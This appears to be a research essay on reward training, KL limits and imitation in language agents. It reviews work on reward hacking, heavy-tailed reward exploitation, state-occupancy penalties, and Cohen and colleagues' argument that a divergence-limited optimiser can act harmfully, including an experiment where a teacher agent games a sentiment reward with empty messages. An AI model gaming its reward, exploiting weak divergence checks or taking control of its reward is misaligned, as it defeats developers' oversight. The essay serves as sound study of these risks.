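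The behaviour changes by far more than one bit. Suppose the original program chooses between two moves at each turn and plays the better one 99% of the time, while the reversed program plays the worse one 99% of the time. Encoding the reversed program's moves with the original program's code takes an extra 6.5 bits per move, or 260 bits over a game of 40 moves. So an edit that takes few bits to describe can produce a policy with a large KL divergence from the original. Millidge similarly notes that in large models a small change in the weights can be a large change in policy space.

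Schulman's proof is compatible with such a change. He describes the bits from reward training as identifying which of a set of possible reward functions applies. One bit is enough to choose between two opposite goals, and 20 are enough to choose among a million. Training doesn't have to specify the goal in full if the model can already represent it.

It is less certain that language models work like this. The chess program has a sign to reverse because its designers separated its goal from its knowledge, and nobody designed a language model that way. A language model's aims, if it has any, might be spread across many habits that training would have to change one by one. But a base model probably already contains mechanisms for pursuing goals, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest. An instruction of a few words can also make a chat model argue the opposite side of a question. A short description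 can therefore redirect a model's behaviour, but this doesn't establish that reward training makes the same kind of change permanently.

The imitator view would be stronger if reward training had only narrow effects. Ord suspects that, because reward training supplies so few bits, models will improve greatly on the tasks they train on and much less elsewhere. But his hypothesis concerns abilities, and a model could gain few new abilities outside its training tasks while using the ones it has for different ends. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results can't settle whether the effects are narrow, and neither can a count of the bits in the update. A better test would compare a model's choices before and after reward training in situations where different aims lead to different actions.

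## Does the picture hold for agents that act over many steps?

Code lengths are calculated the same way for agents, but they are harder to interpret. An agent chooses part of the text that it later reads, so a model can predict recorded behaviour perfectly and still predict the results of its own actions badly. Small differences between models also add up over a long task. In one experiment, the individual actions of reward-trained agents were only somewhat unlikely under the model they started from, but their successful trajectories were typically about 10^99 times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one.

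### The code length of a trajectory

Each step of a trajectory multiplies its probability by

policy(action | history) × environment(next observation | history, action)

where the action includes any reasoning the agent writes. The trajectory's code length is therefore the code length of its actions plus that of its observations. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, point out that the environment's factor is the same for every agent. It therefore cancels in the log-likelihood ratio between two agents, which depends only on what each would have done at every step.

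The KL divergence between two agents is likewise a sum over steps. Suppose a starting model chooses evenly between two commands, and training raises the first one's probability to 68%. The divergence is about 0.1 bits, which would be hard to notice in a single choice. Over 50 such choices it adds up to nearly 5 bits, so a typical trajectory of the trained agent is almost 30 times as likely under its own policy as under the starting model.

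This sum is an average over the histories that the first agent reaches, which depend on its own choices. An early action determines which files, web pages or error messages fill the rest of the context. If the starting model opens a certain file once in 1,000 attempts and the trained agent always opens it, the trained agent does the rest of its work in contexts that the starting model almost never reaches. The starting model's usual behaviour is then weak evidence of how it would act in those contexts.

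### Actions are not evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a deeper problem with using a predictor as an agent. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. In recordings, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model trained on these recordings learns that the prize is in whichever box the player opens, which fits the data exactly.

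Now the model plays without information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is one half. The prediction is wrong because the model's own choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence about what the box contains. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses P(prize | box 1), which is 1, when it should use P(prize | do(box 1)), which is 1/2. The "do" marks an intervention, which is an action set from outside.

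In this example, the model's code for a frog is infinitely long. If the expert is right only 90% of the time, the model uses the earlier 90/10 code. It then needs an average of 0.47 bits to encode the result of the expert's choice but 1.74 bits to encode the result of its own, compared with 1 bit for an even guess. So a model can have the lowest possible log-loss on its training data and still predict the results of its own actions worse than chance.

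The mistake can also reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own choices as the expert's, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by 6. A loss multiplies them by 1/3, so the odds double each time the model plays machine 3 and loses. In three runs of 20 rounds, this model settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

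Language models read their own output alongside everyone else's text, so they can mistake their own guesses for evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell". Once the guess is in the text, the model may treat it as evidence and repeat it with more confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations reveal the missing information, as when an agent can look up the author.

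Douglas and colleagues add a related problem about the agent's future actions. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model trained on these players and conditioned on winning will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, as if a random player were going to finish the game. But if it started with a diamond, the same conditioning would make it play two more and win.

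Further training on the model's own successful games fixes this. Diamond openings now always win and heart openings win half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining also removes the first problem, and suggest that this is one reason reinforcement learning makes predictive models more capable. Their demonstrations use small models on simple games, so they show how the problems arise but not how much the problems affect large language models.

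This limits how far a reward-trained policy can be understood as a conditioned predictor. Conditioning a base model on success only once makes it imitate the successful people in its training data, and their behavior may not be the best way for the model itself to act.

### Predicting actions and predicting the world

An agent's network can give probabilities both for the next action, as a policy, and for what the environment will return, as a *world model*. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhihui Zhu, 2026) treats both as conditional distributions taken from one joint distribution over actions and observations. Pretraining on text can train both at once, because human writing describes what people do and what happens next.

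Standard reinforcement learning trains only the policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, restore the other job with a method called PaW, which minimises

reward-training loss + λ × loss on the next observation

in a single network. The observations come from the agent's own attempts, so the method needs no extra interaction. The weight λ shrinks as the agent succeeds more often.

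The researchers tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Success rate (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO with PaW | 77.9 | 68.6 |
| PaW with ordinary log-loss on observations | 68.5 | 57.2 |
| PaW with actions and observations mismatched | 72.2 | 61.2 |
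| PaW with random tokens as observations | 69.8 | 60.8 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the observations no longer matched the actions, which suggests that the model benefits from learning what its actions do. Gains were smaller for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 3 to 4 percentage points, and were about 1 point with GRPO on questions that required web-style searches.

The third row matters most for the compression view. With log-loss, the objective that produces the best code for observations, the agent did worse than with no observation loss. Lu and colleagues attribute this to noise such as product names and random identifiers. Log-loss raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it has the largest effect on tokens the model can't predict. PaW's loss raises the score in proportion to p(1 − p) and excludes tokens whose probability is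 above 20%. For a random identifier with a probability of 0.001, this factor is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under log-loss. The agent seems to benefit from predicting some parts of its environment, but not from compressing all of it.

The largest gain was for Llama 3.2 3B on WebShop. Its success rate rose from 4.0% with GRPO alone to 62.2%. The model had rarely earned a reward before, but observations provide information even when an attempt fails, as Schulman anticipated. Lu and colleagues caution that PaW predicts only one step ahead and that they tested it on fairly simple tasks.

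Li and colleagues argue that acting and predicting compete for a network's capacity. In these results, the same network became a better agent while it trained on prediction, so the two don't always conflict. The harm from log-loss could come from competition, but it could equally come from noisy gradients.

Other developers avoid the issue by giving the world model its own parameters. *CoMAP* (2026) trains a policy and a separate world model together on the policy's own interactions. *ObsSpec* (2026) also updates both from the same attempts, using ordinary log-loss on the observations to train the world model. That world model has to adapt as the policy changes, because different actions lead to different observations. *Model What Matters* (2026) keeps a single network but uses the policy's later responses to select which observations the network learns to predict.

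### Attempts and turns

On mathematics problems, base models often overtake reward-trained ones when both get many attempts. Agents are also limited by the number of turns within each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced *Pass@(K,T)*, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each attempt has at most T turns. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the director's name and then for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't give it the second search.

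Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that required searches. With 64 attempts per question, each of up to five turns, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 director-type test questions, and the starting model solved 77. On a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse, with 33.5% compared with 36.3% for the starting model. On mathematics problems without a search tool, both solved 84 of 100.

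They conclude that reinforcement learning extends what agents can do on tasks whose steps depend on each other, but their evidence is thin. On these tasks, the trained agent correctly answered five questions it had missed before training and missed one it had previously answered correctly. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The split was the same on questions that needed two unrelated searches, so the benefit wasn't specific to dependent steps.

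*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on several tasks and found that the trained agents still outperformed the starting models with up to 128 attempts. The result also held for two other training algorithms and two other models. In terms of code length, training made some solutions common that would have taken more than about 7 bits to encode under the starting model.

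Both papers call their starting models base models, but Zhai and colleagues started from a model that was already instruction-tuned, and the names Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B normally refer to chat models. The studies therefore measure what agentic training adds to an already tuned model.

The advantage depended on having enough turns. FrozenLake is a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, DeepCoder-MT involves writing and revising programs, BFCL tests the use of software tools, and InterCode-SQL consists of database queries. These are Qwen3-4B's results with eight attempts per task, when the agent had either a quarter of the usual turn limit or all of it:

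| Tasks solved (%) | Quarter, starting model | Quarter, trained | Full, starting model | Full, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Some tasks can't be finished in a quarter of the turns, but Zhu and colleagues calculated how many can, and both models finished well below that number. The weakness seems to come from always training with a generous turn limit. When they varied the limit during training, the trained agent beat the starting model on all four tasks even with a quarter of the turns, and it did at least as well as before with the full number of turns.

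### Better trajectories without better actions

To find out where the gains came from, Zhu and colleagues collected intermediate states from both models' trajectories, sampled 16 actions from each model in every state, and compared the actions' average quality. In FrozenLake, they measured an action's quality by its exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards. For programs, they used the share of tests passed.

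| States in which the trained agent acted better (%) | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled states | 42.8 | 46.8 |
| States after an error | 65.7 | 67.3 |

The trained agent's typical action was thus no better than the starting model's, and perhaps slightly worse, but the agent recovered better from mistakes. From the same error states, it finished 51.3% of FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% for the starting model, and 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 22.9%. Its advantage also grew later in the trajectory.

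The researchers created these errors artificially, by making a random bad move or having a smaller model damage the program, and they call the resulting states proxies. But a test with real errors on BFCL had a similar result. After a failed tool call, the trained agent corrected the error on its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

The scores may also undervalue some of the trained agent's actions, because an action that scores poorly can still be sensible for an agent that makes mistakes and can correct them. A program that fails many tests can reveal what is wrong, and a cautious detour in FrozenLake loses value only if the agent would otherwise have played perfectly. One exception suggests that the pattern isn't inherent in reinforcement learning, since an agent trained with GiGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, also made better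 single moves in FrozenLake.

### Reading a ratio of 228 nats

Zhu and colleagues then used Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, to measure how likely the trained agent's actions were under the starting model. Those actions had an average code length of 12.20 nats (17.6 bits), compared with 10.25 nats (14.8 bits) for the starting model's own actions. Zhu and colleagues call these values per-token, but their formula adds up all the tokens in an action. A true per-token figure of 12.20 nats would mean the average token had a probability of about 1 in 200,000, which is implausible for fluent text.

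The difference of 1.95 nats means that the starting model gives the trained agent's typical action about one seventh the probability it gives its own. The two distributions overlap considerably, so it would often be impossible to tell from a single action which agent took it.

The researchers summed the log-likelihood ratio between the trained and starting models over each whole trajectory. The sum averaged about 228 nats for the trained agent's successful trajectories and 26 for the starting model's. Since e^228 is about 10^99, the trained model gives its own typical successful trajectory about 10^99 times the probability that the starting model gives it.

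The 12.20 and 228 figures are not fully comparable. The code lengths cover only the tokens of each action, while the ratio also includes the agent's reasoning, which can be much longer. Much of the 228 nats could therefore come from changes in how the agent reasons, with little change in what it does. The code lengths also come from running two agents' actions through one model, whereas the ratio comes from running one trajectory through two models.

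A large total can come from small changes spread over many tokens. If a trajectory contained 10,000 tokens of reasoning and actions, 228 nats would be 0.023 nats per token, making each token about 2.3% more likely on average under the trained model. Part of that could come from the trained model being more confident in general. The starting model's successful trajectories were also more likely under the trained model, by 26 nats, although on average a model's ordinary output can't have a higher log-probability under another model than under its own. The likely explanations are that the researchers kept only successes, which training makes more likely, and that they generally sampled at a low temperature, which tends to produce text that also has a high probability under a sharpened model.

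Trajectory length explains little of the gap. When Zhu and colleagues compared trajectories of similar length on the same tasks, the trained agent's ratios were still 185.9 nats higher on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 nats higher on BFCL.

They suggest that training makes the model better at combining plausible actions into long sequences, and that this may explain how it solves tasks that the starting model fails in many attempts. This is reasonable, but the ratio alone can't establish it, because it concerns one exact sequence of words. Any particular long trajectory is extremely improbable, even under the model that produced it, and most tasks can be solved in many ways. On BFCL, a gap of 805.8 nats corresponds to a factor of about 10^350, yet training Qwen3-4B raised the share of tasks solved in eight attempts only from 26.4% to 30.2%.

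Zhai and colleagues found that, in their trained agent's successful trajectories, tokens in search queries averaged 0.73 nats under the starting model, while tokens in the reasoning averaged 1.12. They infer that training mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds. But search queries often repeat names from the question, which makes them easier to predict anyway. The gap is therefore hard to interpret without the same comparison for the starting model's own trajectories.

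A weak KL penalty does little to restrain a long trajectory. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.001. Even if training applied the penalty to the whole sum of 228 nats, it would subtract only 0.23, less than a quarter of a reward of 1 for success.

### Comparing agents on shared trajectories

Measuring the KL divergence between agents directly takes a lot of computation, because each agent has to run and every other agent has to score its trajectories. Agent Behavior Maps use a fixed set of recorded trajectories instead. For each recorded action, an agent's model calculates the log-probability of taking that action in the same situation. Fujikawa and colleagues subtract the agent's average log-probability, which removes its overall level of confidence, and use the remaining numbers as its coordinates. Agents that are likely to take the same actions in the same situations are close together.

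One way to build such a map is to treat each step as a separate coordinate, and the other is to first add up the log-probabilities over each trajectory. Fujikawa and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error for both methods, but only for agents that are already similar and whose trajectories resemble the recorded ones. The bound grows roughly in proportion to trajectory length for the first method and to the square of that length for the second.

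They tested the maps against directly measured divergences for eight models on ALFWorld. The step-based distances ranked the 28 pairs of models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but typically overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5. The trajectory-based distances had a rank correlation of 0.94 and overestimated it by a factor of 74. Likelihoods on shared trajectories can therefore show which agents are more alike, but they give poor estimates of the divergence in bits.

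Fujikawa and colleagues then mapped 100 openly available models using 500 ALFWorld trajectories. They predicted each model's success rate on new ALFWorld tasks from the results of its neighbours on the map. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. Neighbours also tended to take similar sequences of actions, even after the researchers accounted for success rate and size. The map worked less well on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, where the correlation was only 0.28, compared with 0.64 for predictions from model size.

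The average log-likelihood, which the map discards, was a weak predictor even on ALFWorld, with a correlation of 0.20. The overall probability an agent assigns to recorded actions is much less informative than which actions it assigns high probability in which situations. This difference also matters for detectors based on likelihood.

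## Does staying close to a predictor keep an agent's behaviour acceptable?

If a policy's KL divergence from a base model is small enough, the policy can't often do something that the base model almost never does. But reward training can push the divergence far above that level, and the guarantee covers only behaviour that is rare under the base model. Even an ideal predictor of careful people gives some probability to things those people would never do, and a policy trained to maximise reward can exploit that.

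### What a limit on divergence guarantees

Suppose a base model produces some bad outcome with probability q, and a reward-trained policy produces it with probability p. Sort all possible trajectories into two groups, bad and not bad. Grouping outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so KL(policy||base), in bits, is at least

p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The parts of this expression that don't involve q add up to at least −1 bit, which gives a simpler limit:

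p ≤ (KL + 1) / log2(1/q)

The denominator is the code length of the bad outcome under the base model. The longer expression gives the exact maximum for p:

| KL divergence over the whole trajectory | Maximum if the base probability is one in a million | Maximum if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1 bit | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 bits | 55% | 37% |
| 20 bits | 100% | 70% |

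The guarantee is useful for outcomes that require a long and very unlikely sequence of actions. If an outcome has a code length of 5,000 bits under the base model, a policy within 20 bits of that model produces it at most 0.4% of the time. An outcome that the base model gives zero probability stays impossible at any finite divergence.

The guarantee is weak for outcomes that are merely rare. Keeping a one-in-a-million outcome below one in 1,000 would require a divergence under 0.009 bits. In the earlier example with three answers, raising the right one from 20% to 65% took 0.68 bits on a single question. The limit is loose because KL divergence is an average over trajectories. If a policy behaves like the base model 93% of the time and badly the other 7%, the 93% adds almost nothing to the divergence.

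Developers usually restrain a policy with a KL penalty rather than a fixed limit on divergence. At the optimum, the penalty can't exceed the reward gained, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 1/β nats, where β is the penalty's coefficient. For the typical values of β that Che and colleagues give, this upper limit is between 20 and 1,000 nats. In Zhu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment, the trained agent's successful trajectories were on average 228 nats more likely under the trained model than under the starting one. A divergence of 228 nats could make an outcome certain even if its probability under the starting model was one in 10^99.

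### Quality against divergence

Most research on KL limits concerns reward hacking and its effect on average quality, not rare disasters. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as a lossy compression of human aims, since a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. A KL limit keeps the policy close to its starting point, where researchers hope the reward is still a good guide to those aims.

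Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far that hope holds. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the large model's score, which counted as the true reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gain in true reward followed

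best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. On the best-of-n curve, the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak, if the curve holds that far. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

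These results support stopping early, but they don't establish a divergence that is safe in every setting. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the true reward and to lower it. Gao and colleagues explain that some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting reward, while a very small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially. They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled at a lower divergence, but the true reward at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

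Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons between pairs of responses and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2sM)))

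where s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the expected best of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. If s is 1, 300,000 comparisons can support a budget of about 13 nats, and a thousand times as many would raise the maximum gain by only 23%.

Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found the best true reward that each proxy could deliver. The square root of ln M explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. The tests used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples but no reinforcement learning. The formula also limits only how much a policy can gain, not how much harm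 it can do with the same budget.

### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A policy can also do a lot of reward hacking while staying close to the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

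The construction leaves most outputs alone and makes a few extreme ones more common. Suppose the base model's output has a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise the average reward by about 15 in either of these ways:

| Reward threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | Policy's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

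At a higher threshold, the policy needs to exceed it less often to get the same gain, which reduces its divergence from the base model. Outputs above that threshold are also rarer under the base model, but this adds too little divergence to offset the reduction. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^−t, the same gain would require a divergence of about 15 nats at either threshold. If the extreme rewards are errors, as they are when true quality has a light tail, the policy gets a very high measured reward with practically no improvement in quality.

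Kwa and colleagues also prove that when error and quality are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Independence is a strong assumption, however. If a reward model's errors occur only on mediocre outputs, and some are large overestimates, mediocre outputs will get the highest scores, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

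Their tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly suggested that the rewards have light tails. Rewards for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of over 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A more powerful search might find worse cases.

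A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for passing a program's tests, rules out this failure but not reward hacking, and it doesn't suit every task. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping its reward would give it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but training might not find one, even with a heavy-tailed reward. Whether it does also depends on how the penalty is set and how training proceeds.

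### Limiting the states an agent visits

Agents present a further difficulty, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated patient with diabetes. The measured reward includes the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

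They propose comparing how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, known as its *occupancy measure*. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is

average under the policy of (policy frequency / base frequency) − 1

Suppose the measured and true rewards have a correlation of r over the behaviour of the base policy. If both gains are in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

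true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 and the other values stay the same, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from.

A limit on χ² divergence restricts how much rare outcomes can increase far more tightly than a limit on KL divergence does. A policy that keeps half of the base model's probability and drops the rest has a χ² divergence of 1 and a KL divergence of 1 bit. But a one-in-a-million outcome can rise to only 0.1% under a χ² limit of 1, compared with 6.8% under a KL limit of 1 bit. The heavy-tailed example above, which has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000, has a χ² divergence of about 100,000.

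In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose control, the reward omitted or distorted something important. These are the median true rewards over five runs, using each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
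| Measured reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Every kind of penalty prevented the worst results. In glucose control, only the penalties on states allowed a real improvement over the base policy, and in the pandemic task even those fell far short of training on the true reward. Choosing the best penalty strength this way requires the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on states also worked over a wider range of strengths.

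The glucose example is compatible with the limit on rare outcomes, because that limit depends on the total divergence over a trajectory, which can be large even if each action stays close to the base policy. An ordinary chatbot doesn't influence the prompt it answers, so penalties on states and on actions are equivalent. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues expected this, but their only experiment with a language model used single responses. Their method also needs an extra network to estimate the divergence, because nobody can calculate it directly.

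### An ideal imitator leaves room for bad behaviour

All these limits treat the base policy as the standard of acceptable behaviour. That assumption is doubtful for a language model, because a base model only approximates the people who wrote its training data. An agent can stay close to the model and still behave unlike those people.

Suppose a careful person never deletes a colleague's files, a model of that person gives deletion a probability of 1%, and a policy deletes files 1% of the time. The policy's divergence from the model is zero. The person's divergence from the model is about 0.015 bits, so the model predicts the person very well. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite. Pretraining reduces the divergence of people from the model, which only slightly penalizes the model for giving a small probability to things that people never do.

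In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem remains even with an ideal imitator. They use Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, which is given a record of trusted people's actions. An optimiser then takes over and chooses actions to maximise a utility function U, such as the sum of its rewards, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime.

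Let E be an event that has never happened before, and let v be any target below the highest expected utility the optimiser could achieve. Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that when E occurs, there is a policy whose expected utility is above v and for which

KL(policy||imitator) < Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d

K stands for description length, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through possible policies. The term with ξ is a technicality, since one can often choose v to make the product a simple number. (The published version divides Δ by log 2. That changes nothing if the logarithms are in base 2 and makes the limit looser than necessary if they are natural.)

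To prove this, Cohen and colleagues add an instruction to each program in the mixture: behave as before until E happens, then find a policy with expected utility above v and follow it. The instruction adds at most Δ bits, so the altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data seen before then cannot change their relative weights. When E happens, the altered programs still hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the new policy gives it.

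The policy's total divergence from the predictor doesn't grow with time. If Δ were 100 bits, the policy could take a million actions at an average of 0.0001 bits each. The same property makes Solomonoff's mixture a very good predictor, but here the program it learns to predict is a reward maximiser.

More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Proposition 2 shows that this achieves little, because the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T". Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of a billion, have very short descriptions, so there is always a later step that is simple to describe. The proposition doesn't establish how long the optimiser would have to wait for it. Cohen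 and colleagues reply that simple surprises are common in practice, citing the odd road conditions that self-driving cars keep encountering.

The theorem concerns high utility, not harm. Cohen and colleagues link high utility to harm by citing earlier work on why near-maximal reward is often a bad sign, for instance because an agent could secure it permanently by taking control of how its reward is set. If every policy that can reach v is harmful, an optimiser with a budget of Δ bits will choose a harmful one.

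### Do reward-maximising policies have short descriptions?

Much depends on whether Δ is small. The argument for a small Δ is that "find whatever earns the most reward and do it" is a short instruction, even if the resulting behaviour is complicated. For example, a short program can play perfect chess by listing the rules and searching every possible game. It would not finish in the lifetime of the universe, but description length ignores running time, so perfect chess counts as simple.

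A neural network has limited computation for each action, so it can't contain that program in any useful form. A fast program that plays chess well may need far more bits. The utility function, too, is short only if the agent observes its rewards and just has to add them up. If the reward comes from a large reward model whose scores the agent never sees, a program that maximises the reward has to contain that model or a good approximation of it. The theorem still holds, but Δ may then be too large for it to be useful.

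Real networks may also be less uncertain in unfamiliar situations than an ideal imitator would be. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts at controlling simulated robots. In situations unlike those in the demonstrations, the networks became more confident, and the spread of their predicted actions fell almost to zero. A KL penalty towards such a network is hard to exploit, but it keeps the policy close to a confident and often poor guess. In their experiments, the penalty made training slow and unstable. These networks produced simple bell-shaped distributions over movements, so language models may behave differently.

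### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's side, and the base version of Mistral's language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small sentiment model's score of how positive the reply was. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent's design enforced a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

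The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so many more of them fit into a conversation, and each one earns a reward. If an ordinary exchange took 32 tokens and an empty one took 8, the token limit would allow eight ordinary exchanges, worth at most 8 points in total, or 32 empty ones, worth 16.

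Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the agent could stay silent with almost no further divergence. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent could also switch from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns. With only 10 nats, it was moderately successful at keeping the conversation empty.

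In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo picked the base model's transcript over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. It also rated the base model's transcript more complex or unpredictable in 71% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 96% with the 20-nat agent.

By the calculation at the start of this section, 10 nats lets an agent always do something the base model does once in 22,000 attempts, and 20 nats lets it always do something the base model does once in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was closer to the model than to the people the model imitates. But they are guessing about the training data, which they did not examine.

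Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total divergence budget left empty messages about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20. The divergence per token had halved, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. Developers who monitor divergence per token could therefore miss a change that affects the whole conversation.

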